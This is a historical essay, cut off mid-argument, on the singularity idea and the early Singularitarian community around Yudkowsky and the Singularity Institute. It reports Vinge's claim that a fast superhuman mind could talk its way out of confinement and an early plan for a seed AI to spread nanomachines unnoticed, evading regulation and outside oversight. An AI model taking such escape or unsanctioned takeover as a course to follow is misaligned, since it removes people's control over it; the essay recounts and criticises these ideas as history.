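# The Technological Singularity and the Identity of the Early AI Safety Community

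## What "the singularity" meant and which groups took it up

The technological singularity is a predicted point in history when technology changes human life so much that ordinary expectations about the future stop being useful. In most versions, the change comes from the creation of an intelligence greater than the human one. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors developed the idea between the 1950s and the 2000s, but few academics paid attention. Its keenest followers met on internet mailing lists. In 2000, three people from that community founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the first organisation devoted to what people now call AI safety. The institute's stated purpose was to build a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence.

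The Singularity Institute later changed its name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known founder, told readers to forget the word "singularity". People still disagree about how to interpret the community's early attachment to it. Some see a mistake that the community found and corrected by itself, and others see a label that could be dropped without losing anything important. Critics have seen a religion of the end times, or an ideology that drives people to build the machines it warns about. Much of this disagreement depends on which singularity people mean, because the word has been used for at least three different ideas, and someone can believe one while rejecting the others.

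### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Later writers trace the historical use of the word to *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. This is a single sentence in a long essay, and it does not mention intelligent machines. The wording is Ulam's, so nobody can be sure that von Neumann used the term.

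The idea of machines that design better machines comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

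Six years later, Good (1965) turned this into a definition and an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He opens the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which may surprise a modern reader.

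Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In that piece, he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable, knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to be intelligible.

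Vinge gave a fuller statement ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the event as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge saw four ways of reaching it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. On that basis, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

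Vinge expected a rupture because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to other animals, and it would use some of that speed to create even more intelligent minds. Vinge considered this superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of new technology, and he judged that von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

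Vinge did not believe anyone could stop this. Advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure somebody else got there first. He also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine, since a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think of helpful advice that would also set it free. He named human extinction as one possible outcome, but added that people were the initiators and had some freedom to set the initial conditions, as a small thing can trigger an avalanche. If the event is coming anyway and its beginnings are open to influence, then a few people who see it early have a great deal to do. That idea could plausibly hold a small organisation together, probably better than any predicted date could.

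The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to its largest audience with his popular 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the singularity as a period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. In an essay on accelerating returns, Kurzweil (2001) had already argued that people expect change to be linear when it is exponential, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and the dates he gave became famous. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly predicted an AI able to do anything a human can in 2029, and that in 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the technology they have made. *The Singularity Is Far*, a review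 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarized the book's promise as the fulfillment of the dreams of the ancient religions, including eternal life.

In Vinge's version the human era ends, whereas in Kurzweil's humans merge with the machines and carry on. Kurzweil's exponential curve also has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it is finite at every date. This is true even if, as Kurzweil believed, the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. The year 2045 is when this smooth curve crosses a level he considered momentous.

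### Three schools under one name

This confusion already existed among the Extropians. They were transhumanists, people who think humans should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and their mailing list was the main place where people argued about such ideas in the 1990s. One of them observed in a November 1996 message, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, that some members took the singularity to be a literally infinite rate of progress, while others took it to be an event horizon past which earlier people could not understand what came later. The writer added that humanity was arguably already in the middle of a singularity by the second definition.

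Yudkowsky (2007) sorted uses of "the singularity" into three schools. He distinguished each school's core claim, which is fairly modest, from its more ambitious strong claim.

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that people wrongly expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, because advances in technology speed up further advances. The strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark. Extending the curve requires assuming that whatever has kept it smooth will continue to do so, even after the researchers who produce the progress are no longer human.

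*Event horizon* is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years and their brains have produced every technology there is, so once technology improves on the brain itself, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, which makes the future after the singularity absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, since you must play at its level to know where it will move. Vinge had said much the same to *Wired* in January 1995, explaining that he chose the name "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Elon University keeps the passage in its collection of early predictions.

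The strong claim assumes that if nobody can predict the moves, nobody can predict anything. The chess example does not support this, because a weak player who has no idea where Deep Blue will move next can still predict with great confidence who will win. The Extropians had also discussed this question when they debated Vinge's idea in 1998. Finney (1998) opened one thread with the tempting comparison that people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people, and asked whether posthumans really were beyond understanding.

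*Intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. If brain-computer interfaces made people smarter, those people would probably use the extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The school's strong claim, modeled on nuclear fission, is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process reaches superintelligence, an intellect far above the best human minds, before it meets any physical limit. Progress need not follow an exponential or any other smooth curve, but the average must stay above one. At an average of 0.9, a first improvement would lead to ten in total, including itself, and then the process would stop.

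Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes the world of 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. A strong believer in the event horizon has to object that humans can't predict what such a mind would do. A strong believer in the intelligence explosion has to object that the curve is far too slow, since the minds doing the research would by then run at the speed of transistors.

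He did not explain how the event horizon and intelligence explosion views conflict, but the conflict matters more for an organisation that meant to design a benevolent AI. The claim that self-improvement will carry a machine up to its physical limits is already a forecast about superhuman minds, and the claim that a machine with good aims will keep them is a bolder one. If the future past the singularity were absolutely unpredictable, there would be no point in working on the first superintelligence's aims, because no one could predict what they would lead to. The Institute's programme therefore depended on the intelligence explosion view and was incompatible with the strong form of the event horizon view.

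The three ideas were less separate historically than in this sorting, however. Vinge's 1993 paper contains all of them. He estimated the date from steady hardware progress, expected rapid change because minds would create better minds, and chose the name because every human model would fail at that point. Yudkowsky called the event horizon the original meaning because he credited Vinge with coining the word, which overlooks Ulam's earlier use of it in an obituary. Yudkowsky also rejected some other definitions, including one from the Extropians' FAQ, which had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He complained that this definition came with no argument. His last entry was a mock fourth school, "Apocalyptism", for people who had gathered only that some nerds expected something huge and concluded that it was a religion for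 geeks.

Later philosophers mostly used "the singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took the term's core sense to be Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not either becomes infinite.

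### How an infinite series adds up to four years

A short argument supports the strict sense, which sounds like hyperbole. The researcher Ray Solomonoff published a version of it in 1985, and Yudkowsky was seventeen when he put it to the Extropians. The dispute began when Robin Hanson, later an economist and Yudkowsky's most persistent critic on this question, pointed out that smarter beings might not improve themselves any faster, because getting smarter might become harder as they went along. Yudkowsky (1996) answered with a few lines of arithmetic in a message of 16 November 1996, and two days later he announced a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity", that began with the same argument.

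In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a post on her blog, Papworth (2005) reproduced the essay's opening lines. They state that computing speed doubles every two years, then that it doubles every two years *of work*, and finally that it doubles every two *subjective* years of work. A subjective year is the amount of thinking that a researcher at human speed does in one calendar year. The three statements are equivalent for human researchers, but they differ when the researchers are computer programs, because a program on a machine that runs it at twice human speed does a subjective year's work in six months.

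So let AIs reach human equivalence at time zero and take over the design of computers. Their first doubling of speed takes two calendar years. They now run twice as fast, and the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years.

The series contains infinitely many doublings, all within four years. After *n* doublings, 4 ÷ 2ⁿ years remain, so the AIs reach a thousand times their original speed about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and a million times their original speed about two minutes before it.

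Under steady doubling, by contrast, speed becomes enormous but remains finite on every date. If it doubles every two calendar years, regardless of who does the research, it grows fourfold in four years, about a thousandfold in twenty and about a millionfold in forty.

| Years since human equivalence | Speed if the AIs do the research | Speed with steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
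| 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | no finite value | 4 |

The argument depends on the assumption that every doubling takes the same two subjective years, however many have gone before. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that it would take a more detailed argument to show that power doubles every two subjective years.

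Yudkowsky's four-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of subjective work. If each doubling instead needs *r* times as much work as the one before, while the researchers become twice as fast, it takes *r*/2 times as much calendar time as the last. For *r* below 2, the series adds up to 4 ÷ (2 − *r*) years, which is Yudkowsky's four years when *r* = 1, eight when *r* = 1.5 and forty when *r* = 1.9. At *r* = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years and there is no singularity. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

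Yudkowsky had answered Hanson that recursive doubling can outpace the difficulty of any task, however steeply it rises. That holds for other tasks if the doublings continue, but it does not address Hanson's doubt, which is about the task of doubling the speed itself.

Others on the list disputed the claims about hardware. Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was doubling steadily. He argued that memory was hardly getting faster and that progress came in jumps, with waits for new technology in between. He also distinguished the technological singularity from a mathematical one, calling the former only a fuzzy picture of a point past which prediction fails. His objection about memory could be extended to manufacturing. A faster processor shortens the thinking time but not the months a factory needs to make the next chip. If any part of the cycle takes a fixed amount of calendar time, the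 series of cycle times no longer converges.

Chalmers distinguished this argument from Good's. The halving series describes a *speed explosion*, in which the same minds run ever faster, while Good's argument describes an intelligence explosion, in which the minds get better. Either could happen without the other, but the combination is more dramatic. If each machine takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and this can go on indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits rule this out, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near those limits, so a process that stopped there could still end far above human capacity.

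In the essay, Yudkowsky also estimated that the singularity would come in 2021, based on the computing speeds of the day, their doubling time and the brain's estimated raw processing power. He added that personally he would like to do it sooner. The date depended heavily on these inputs. *Nanotechnology*, a message in the same archive, made the argument with doublings every eighteen months and a brain 100,000 times more powerful than the machines of the time, which gave a limit three years after human equivalence and a singularity in about 2025.

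Yudkowsky's 1996 essay mixes all three of the schools he distinguished in 2007. It bases its date on a hardware trend and its runaway growth on a closed loop, and its announcement described it as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. When he later protested against people who combined the schools indiscriminately, his own early writing was among the examples. He had marked the essay obsolete by then or soon after, and Chalmers noted in 2010 that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed either the date or the reasoning from hardware. He kept Good's loop, which does not depend on a particular growth curve.

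### The groups

The idea of the singularity gained its following outside universities. Chalmers wrote his paper after being invited to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference. He noted that the discussion had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Institute's workshops, and that academics had resisted it, perhaps because it was so speculative. The same few people therefore appear in several of the groups that took up the idea. Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were all Extropians. Yudkowsky published a set of "Singularitarian Principles" at the start of 2000, began his own mailing list within weeks and helped found the Institute that summer. Later in the decade, he and Hanson wrote for a blog about errors in human reasoning. The community of readers that formed around the blog and its successor, LessWrong, became known as the rationality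 community. Many of them first read about the intelligence explosion there, among essays on probability and bias.

Most of the dates below follow the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It dates the Institute's creation to July 2000, as does a note in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which Yudkowsky updated after the Institute was created. The *Timeline* dates the Institute's change of name to 2012, which is slightly too early.

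- **1991:** The Extropians open their mailing list.
- **6 February 2000:** The first message goes out on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a list for discussing superintelligence and similarly extreme prospects.
- **27 July 2000:** Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **2006:** The Institute holds the first Singularity Summit, a public conference that it repeats every year until 2012.
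- **2006:** The blog Overcoming Bias begins, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers.
- **2009:** Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- **January 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

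## The first Singularitarians and their plan to bring the singularity about

In November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom, in *Fortune* magazine. Several Extropians had talked on their mailing list about introducing this person to the group, but none had got in touch. In the message, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky explained that he was making the introduction himself because taking action was apparently foreign to them.

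Over the next four years, he turned this impatience into a movement with a name, a mailing list, a set of principles and a plan to create a greater-than-human intelligence by 2010. The first people to call themselves Singularitarians thought that the world was in danger, mostly from other technologies, and that a superintelligence could save it. They did not think of their work as AI safety.

### A list for people who wanted to act

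The mailing list opened in April 1999. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, made three complaints about the Extropians' discussions: they rarely dealt with what to do now, the people talking had no resources to do anything, and there were too many poor posts. To fix this, he would approve every member himself, looking for people with time, brains, influence or money. Singularitarians already had more brains than money, so he would require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He would hold enthusiasts with little to offer to the strictest standards.

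He also kept the discussion narrow. Members could propose businesses, ask for web space or report how ordinary people reacted to the idea of the singularity, but they could not discuss ethics, philosophy or whether a given future was desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to argue about those could go back to the Extropians. The rule was sensible for a working group, but it meant that members joined having already decided that the singularity was desirable.

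Yudkowsky still needed the Extropians' open list, which he valued mainly as a meeting place for futurists. When the Extropians began to screen newcomers in November 2000, he objected that this would kill the list.

### The Extropian inheritance

The Extropians had their own written creed, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), which set out seven values, including perpetual progress, self-transformation and rational thinking. Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, wanted people eventually to leave the human condition behind. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) portrayed the group as computer enthusiasts, centred in California, who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments in the process.

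The Singularitarians adopted much of Max More's thinking directly. He preferred technology to prayer and accepted no final intellectual authority. He also held that optimism must lead to action, because faith in a better future makes people passive. Yudkowsky's principles contain all of these ideas.

More, however, had no single goal. He deliberately did not require Extropians to favour any particular technology, rejected utopias as static, and wanted to improve society piecemeal, without any "grand over-arching plan". The Singularitarians did have a single goal, the singularity, and it made most other Extropian projects look like distractions. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide for newcomers, Worley explained that they worked only on the technologies that would get them to the singularity, because after it other advances would either be pointless or come quickly.

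Yudkowsky also borrowed the form of a list of principles. In October 2000, one Extropian urged the others to reread an old version of More's text, which she found easy to remember and chant. Yudkowsky replied that she seemed to care about the same qualities he did, and asked what she thought of his own principles.

### From believer to activist

The term "Singularitarian" had earlier meant someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it to mean someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technological means and works to that end. Believing that a singularity is likely is not enough under this definition, so Vinge, who forecast the event without trying to cause it, would probably not have qualified.

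Yudkowsky called four of the principles definitional because he thought they would hold for every Singularitarian, including an artificial one. The others described what most Singularitarians believed, and a person could reject them and still be a Singularitarian. He revised the text in April 2001, so it combines his original views with later ones.

The principle of *Singularity* concerns what a member expects to happen, and it excludes almost no one. It covers all three senses of the word, since Yudkowsky made room for people who expected only very fast economic growth, people who expected the Earth's mass to become computers, and people who agreed with Vinge that predicting what came next was pointless. He thought they should all divide their effort in about the same way, which seems doubtful, because someone who expects technology to end poverty through faster growth has little reason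 to stake everything on one machine.

Yudkowsky graded *activism* by degree, giving 25 per cent to someone who helps when an opportunity turns up, 50 per cent to someone who looks for opportunities, and 80 per cent to someone who plans and creates them. He was measuring will more than results, and he admitted that for now activism might consist of waiting for something to do.

Under the principle of *Ultratechnology*, the singularity has to be a natural event that people cause with technology. Yudkowsky distinguished technology, such as pressing a button, from magic, such as chanting a spell. A new philosophy that made people wiser would not count, because greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware. Members could have religious motives if they kept them out of the engineering and, preferably, out of the conversation. This rule is relevant to the later charge that the movement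 was itself a religion. The principle also rules out destiny, but Worley told newcomers that Singularitarians considered the singularity inevitable. Yudkowsky thought it was inevitable only if humanity survived long enough, and he doubted that it would.

*Globalism* excludes anyone who wants a private singularity. Yudkowsky imagined a woman who believes that the first person to upload their mind into a computer will win everything, and who wants to be that person. She might well bring about a singularity, but she would not be a Singularitarian. He compared the word to "libertarian", which describes someone who wants liberty for a whole society, whatever their motive. Singularitarians could be entirely selfish, and could even expect the singularity to exterminate humanity, provided they expected it to exterminate them too.

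Yudkowsky said openly that he had written all this down to make the community more cohesive and to give outsiders a simple summary of it. He also hoped to strengthen people's commitments and, to some extent, to shape the members by shaping the idea they identified with.

This is in some tension with his principle of *Independence*, under which each Singularitarian pursues the singularity as a personal goal and would carry on if all the others died. Suppose Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the AI. Yudkowsky held that Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach a goal of their own. He disclaimed any authority over the other Singularitarians, but he had redefined the name, vetted the members of the mailing list and written the plan. He conceded that *Independence* might reflect his own philosophy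 more than the other principles did, and that it was still "a potential rather than an actuality".

### Why they hurried

Yudkowsky used the word *Apotheosis* for the future he hoped for, in which every human being could keep growing in mind and character forever. He wrote that he had started this work because he wanted to solve the world's problems. About 150,000 people die every day, and he could face that fact because he was working to stop those deaths. He described living without the ordinary background guilt of life in a rich country, and told readers they could do the same just by trying to help save the world. This must have been a very attractive offer to a clever young person with no obvious way of helping anyone.

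He argued under *Solidarity* that hurrying was also the safest course. Someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would not change these options, and many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. Governments could impose a long delay only by coercion, which would push the research into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

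The claim that delay changes nothing is the weak step, because delay could change a great deal if people used the time to learn how to give a superintelligence a conscience. Worley came close to this objection. He thought that an AI built immediately would very probably be dangerous, and that research would lower the risk within a few years. He still opposed delay because he expected the same research to bring the singularity closer as well as make it safer, and because people would die in the meantime.

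Although Yudkowsky saw nanotechnology as the great danger, the principle of *Nonsuppression* ruled out trying to ban it. He thought a ban would leave the technology to those who ignored the ban. He also pointed out that for every transhumanist who trusts AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who fears AI and trusts nanotechnology. If each tried to stop the other, both projects would suffer and less far-sighted people would take over. He expected a law against nanotechnology to make the public more willing to accept one against AI, and he did not trust himself to know which research would be necessary. He allowed direct opposition only to a project that attacked first, and readily acknowledged that this attitude came from libertarian science fiction and transhumanist anarcho-capitalism.

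Yudkowsky also had a more philosophical reason for wanting a superior mind. He had first met the word "singularity" in a passage where Vinge wrote that the world would pass beyond human understanding, and he still considered this event-horizon sense central to the idea. It is odd to want something that nobody can understand, but he trusted intelligence itself. He reasoned that everyone he could look back on, including his own past selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because they had not yet discovered the necessary arguments. He was therefore probably wrong too, and a greater mind would find what he had missed. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to know more than people do, but not much of a reason to expect it to care about them, and in the revised text he accepted that it might break them up for their atoms.

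### The plan to reach the singularity by 2010

Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians on 1 January 2000 and welcomed them to the millennium. He did not offer it as a forecast. He wanted to change the future, and he treated this as a choice between actions with uncertain results. The value of an action is the value of each possible future, weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

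V(action) = Σ P(future, given the action) × V(future)

In figures Yudkowsky gave as an illustration, one action has a 30 per cent probability of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent probability of leading to a singularity, while another has probabilities of 20 and 45 per cent. Choosing the second action lowers the probability of war by ten percentage points and that of a singularity by five. If all other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. Yudkowsky never did such calculations in practice, but he concluded from them that a planner should ask how much an action changes the probabilities. His first rule was to avoid losing permanently.

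The permanent loss he feared was a war with nanotechnological weapons, which could sterilize the Earth. He estimated that if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough came first, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in about 2020 and uploading in about 2040. AI would come ten years too late, but it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so a determined group might close the gap. Uploading would come thirty years too late, and nobody could hope to speed it up that much. He therefore set a target of 2010 for the AI, and preferably 2005.

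The whole plan depends on this deadline, but Yudkowsky gave little support for it. He called his dates best guesses and admitted that he could not picture in any detail how the war would start or what the weapons could do at each stage. Neither technology had arrived by the end of 2010.

He proposed to meet the deadline in five steps:

1. **Release a new programming language, Flare.** This was the easiest project to explain, and it would bring in users, contacts and credibility.
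2. **Release an open-source framework for AI programs, Aicore.** Anyone could use the code and improve it, so volunteers would do much of the work. The first applications would help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply.
3. **Let an industry grow around it.** Companies would write modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis, and their profits would pay for better AI.
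4. **Build the seed AI, Elisson.** It would start below human intelligence but be able to redesign itself.
5. **Run it on the best available hardware.** If necessary, the Singularity Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days.

Yudkowsky allowed about four years for the second step to attract a substantial number of users and six years for everything after it. At the time, he had many notes on Flare but no finished design, and he described the first version of Aicore as simply an idea.

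Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to carry the seed AI quickly past the human level, after which it would need physical power. He suggested keeping a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, where he thought a superintelligence might develop full nanotechnology in a couple of days. The plan gave nobody outside the project a say. Tiny machines would spread unnoticed, and the singularity would become public only once they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

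Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would get the work started, but that it would take between $100 million and $1 billion to be confident of finishing. He hoped to raise most of this from Silicon Valley millionaires and wanted the Institute to become their favourite charity. He ruled out venture capital because investors would want to keep the code private and wait for a profit.

He worried, however, that rich donors might want seats on the board. His worst fear was that when the AI was almost ready, the board would grow cautious and lose its nerve, or demand that the engineers build in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He wanted to leave such decisions to whoever understood the AI best. Keeping the code and accounts open would let the staff leave and start again elsewhere if the board interfered.

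After the Institute was founded, Yudkowsky added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute did not currently intend to develop its AI as open source, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He made the change because he now understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources, and he kept the old plan as a fallback. The new plan made the project much smaller, but removed part of his protection against the board, because staff who left could no longer count on taking public code with them.

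### Managing the public and the government

Ideally, Yudkowsky wanted rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in the seed AI, and no interference from politicians or television. He doubted that this would last, because he thought the idea was too powerful to stay within a small group. He therefore planned what different readers would learn, and in what order. Magazine articles would introduce the subject gently and point to websites that explained more, which would lead to the full technical documents. He guessed that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful Singularitarian.

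He had an answer to the worry that this was deceptive. Writers could leave things out, but they could not state anything they did not believe, and readers who went on to the full story should not feel that the introduction had been a lie. Because he expected an AI to take the world apart at the molecular level, he could not honestly describe a few enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, but he could stay vague and let readers imagine whatever they were ready for. He thought the hopes and risks were the same at either scale. That is hard to accept, since a reader might reasonably welcome the enhanced humans and want to stop the AI.

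Yudkowsky also thought the Singularitarians should oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and evade the regulations if they passed. They could keep copies of their work abroad, move the project to Australia or even China, and as a last resort go underground and submit code anonymously. He had already dropped a plan to run the AI across many computers on the internet, partly because such a public project would tempt legislators to intervene. He considered a complete and enforceable ban unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue.

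### Shock levels

Yudkowsky used a scale of *future shock levels* to judge how much a reader could take. People at level zero are at ease with the technology around them, and people at level four are at ease with the consequences of superhuman intelligence. Space exploration belongs around level two, and nanotechnology around level three. Yudkowsky advised writers not to raise readers more than two levels at once. An introductory article for readers at level one or two could mention nanotechnology and AI but should leave out superintelligences that rebuild the solar system.

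The scale soon became a way to classify people. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, said that readers could recognise their own level because lower ones would seem boring and higher ones flaky. The institute said it did not endorse any level as correct. In October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. He joked that New Age believers were at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. In his principles, he put opponents of technology at minus two.

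The SL4 mailing list was named after the highest level on the scale. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by someone who had been on the Extropians' list in the late 1990s, explains that the lists split because most people could not think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already knew. On a separate list, members did not have to persuade each newcomer that superintelligence was worth discussing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and noted that advanced topics were usually preferred to "rehashing the basics". The two groups stayed on good terms, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first online chat.

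A scale like this makes it easy to mistake composure for knowledge. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on LessWrong, objected that people treated higher levels as more correct. If you can predict that you will raise an estimate as you learn more, you should raise it now, so a rational person's estimates should not climb steadily in one direction. A former Singularitarian replied in the discussion that the levels had only ever described which ideas a person was comfortable with, and that being able to discuss a wild scenario did not mean expecting it to happen. That is the correct definition, but on a list where everyone has learned to discuss superintelligence calmly, people could easily mistake doubt about whether it is coming for timidity.

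### Rationality as a personal discipline

Yudkowsky expected the idea of a superior mind not only to stop shocking people but also to change them. He claimed that once you have imagined the most intelligent being you can, "you start to reshape yourself in that entity's image". He thought you cannot equal such a being, or even your own picture of it. But when a decision depends on your emotions or your view of yourself, even a human guess at how the being would think may be more rational than your instincts. With some knowledge of cognitive science, you can then identify more and more of your personality as merely human, and try to eliminate it, counteract it or use it. In his example of Alice, Bob and Carol, he classed gratitude and rank as human habits that AIs with a shared goal would not need.

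More had already made rational thinking and self-improvement Extropian virtues. Yudkowsky added an imagined superintelligence as the standard to aim for, and argued that the effort mattered because people who hoped to build a mind would need to understand their own. In the plan, he reported that his effective intelligence had taken a big jump when he learned to recognise how it feels to rationalize, or invent reasons for something one already wants to believe. He imagined people training themselves to think rationally by watching their own brain scans.

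The members also had rules for arguing. On the 1999 list, they could label a message "RATN" to object to an error in reasoning, and Yudkowsky asked them to name the fallacy if it had a name. Worley told newcomers that most Singularitarians attached little or no emotion to their views and therefore avoided the word "belief". According to Worley, a Singularitarian who was told they were wrong would ask why, and would admit the error if they had no good answer. This flattering self-portrait does not fit Yudkowsky very well. His writing is full of strong feeling and includes a defence of appealing to emotion.

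*My Recollection of How This All Got Started* gives a humbler picture. It is one participant's memory, written more than twenty years later and vague about dates, but it does not flatter the participant. Yudkowsky became absorbed in research on mental biases and in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The participant remembers that Yudkowsky grew so frustrated with the participant's attempts at basic Bayesian reasoning that he wrote a guide to the theorem. By then, many members were convinced that AI would be dangerous, and they were beginning to realize that they did not think well enough to help.

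## How the aim turned from hastening the singularity to surviving it

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about the worst mistake he had made. For years he had tried to bring about a superintelligence as fast as possible, but he had since concluded that his first design, if it had worked at all, would have wiped out humanity. Many insiders believe the field of AI safety began when the Singularitarians took their own plan seriously enough to find the flaw in it.

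Much supports this reading. In 2000, hardly anyone else expected to see a superintelligence, so hardly anyone had a reason to ask what its goals would be. Yudkowsky had a plan, a donor and a reputation that all depended on going ahead, but he decided to stop. He then described his mistake publicly and in embarrassing detail. His messages from the time confirm much of the story, but they also show that others had pointed out the flaw well before he accepted it.

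### The argument from intelligence to benevolence

At first, Yudkowsky saw no need to give the AI good aims, because he had an argument that it would find them for itself. Yudkowsky defended this argument on the Extropians' list in December 1998, and he reconstructed it ten years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. It went roughly like this:

1. There may be an objective fact about what is right, but no human knows what it is.
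2. If there is no such fact, no choice is better than any other, so a planner can ignore that possibility.
3. A superintelligence would be far better than humans at discovering the fact.
4. Once it knew what was right, it would do it.

Building a superintelligence was therefore the right thing to do, if anything was. By the same argument, the fear that it might wipe out humanity was no moral reason to stop it, because if it did, either that was right or nothing was.

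The claim that a planner can ignore a meaningless universe comes from a calculation of expected value. Let *p* be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let every outcome be worth zero if they are not. Then

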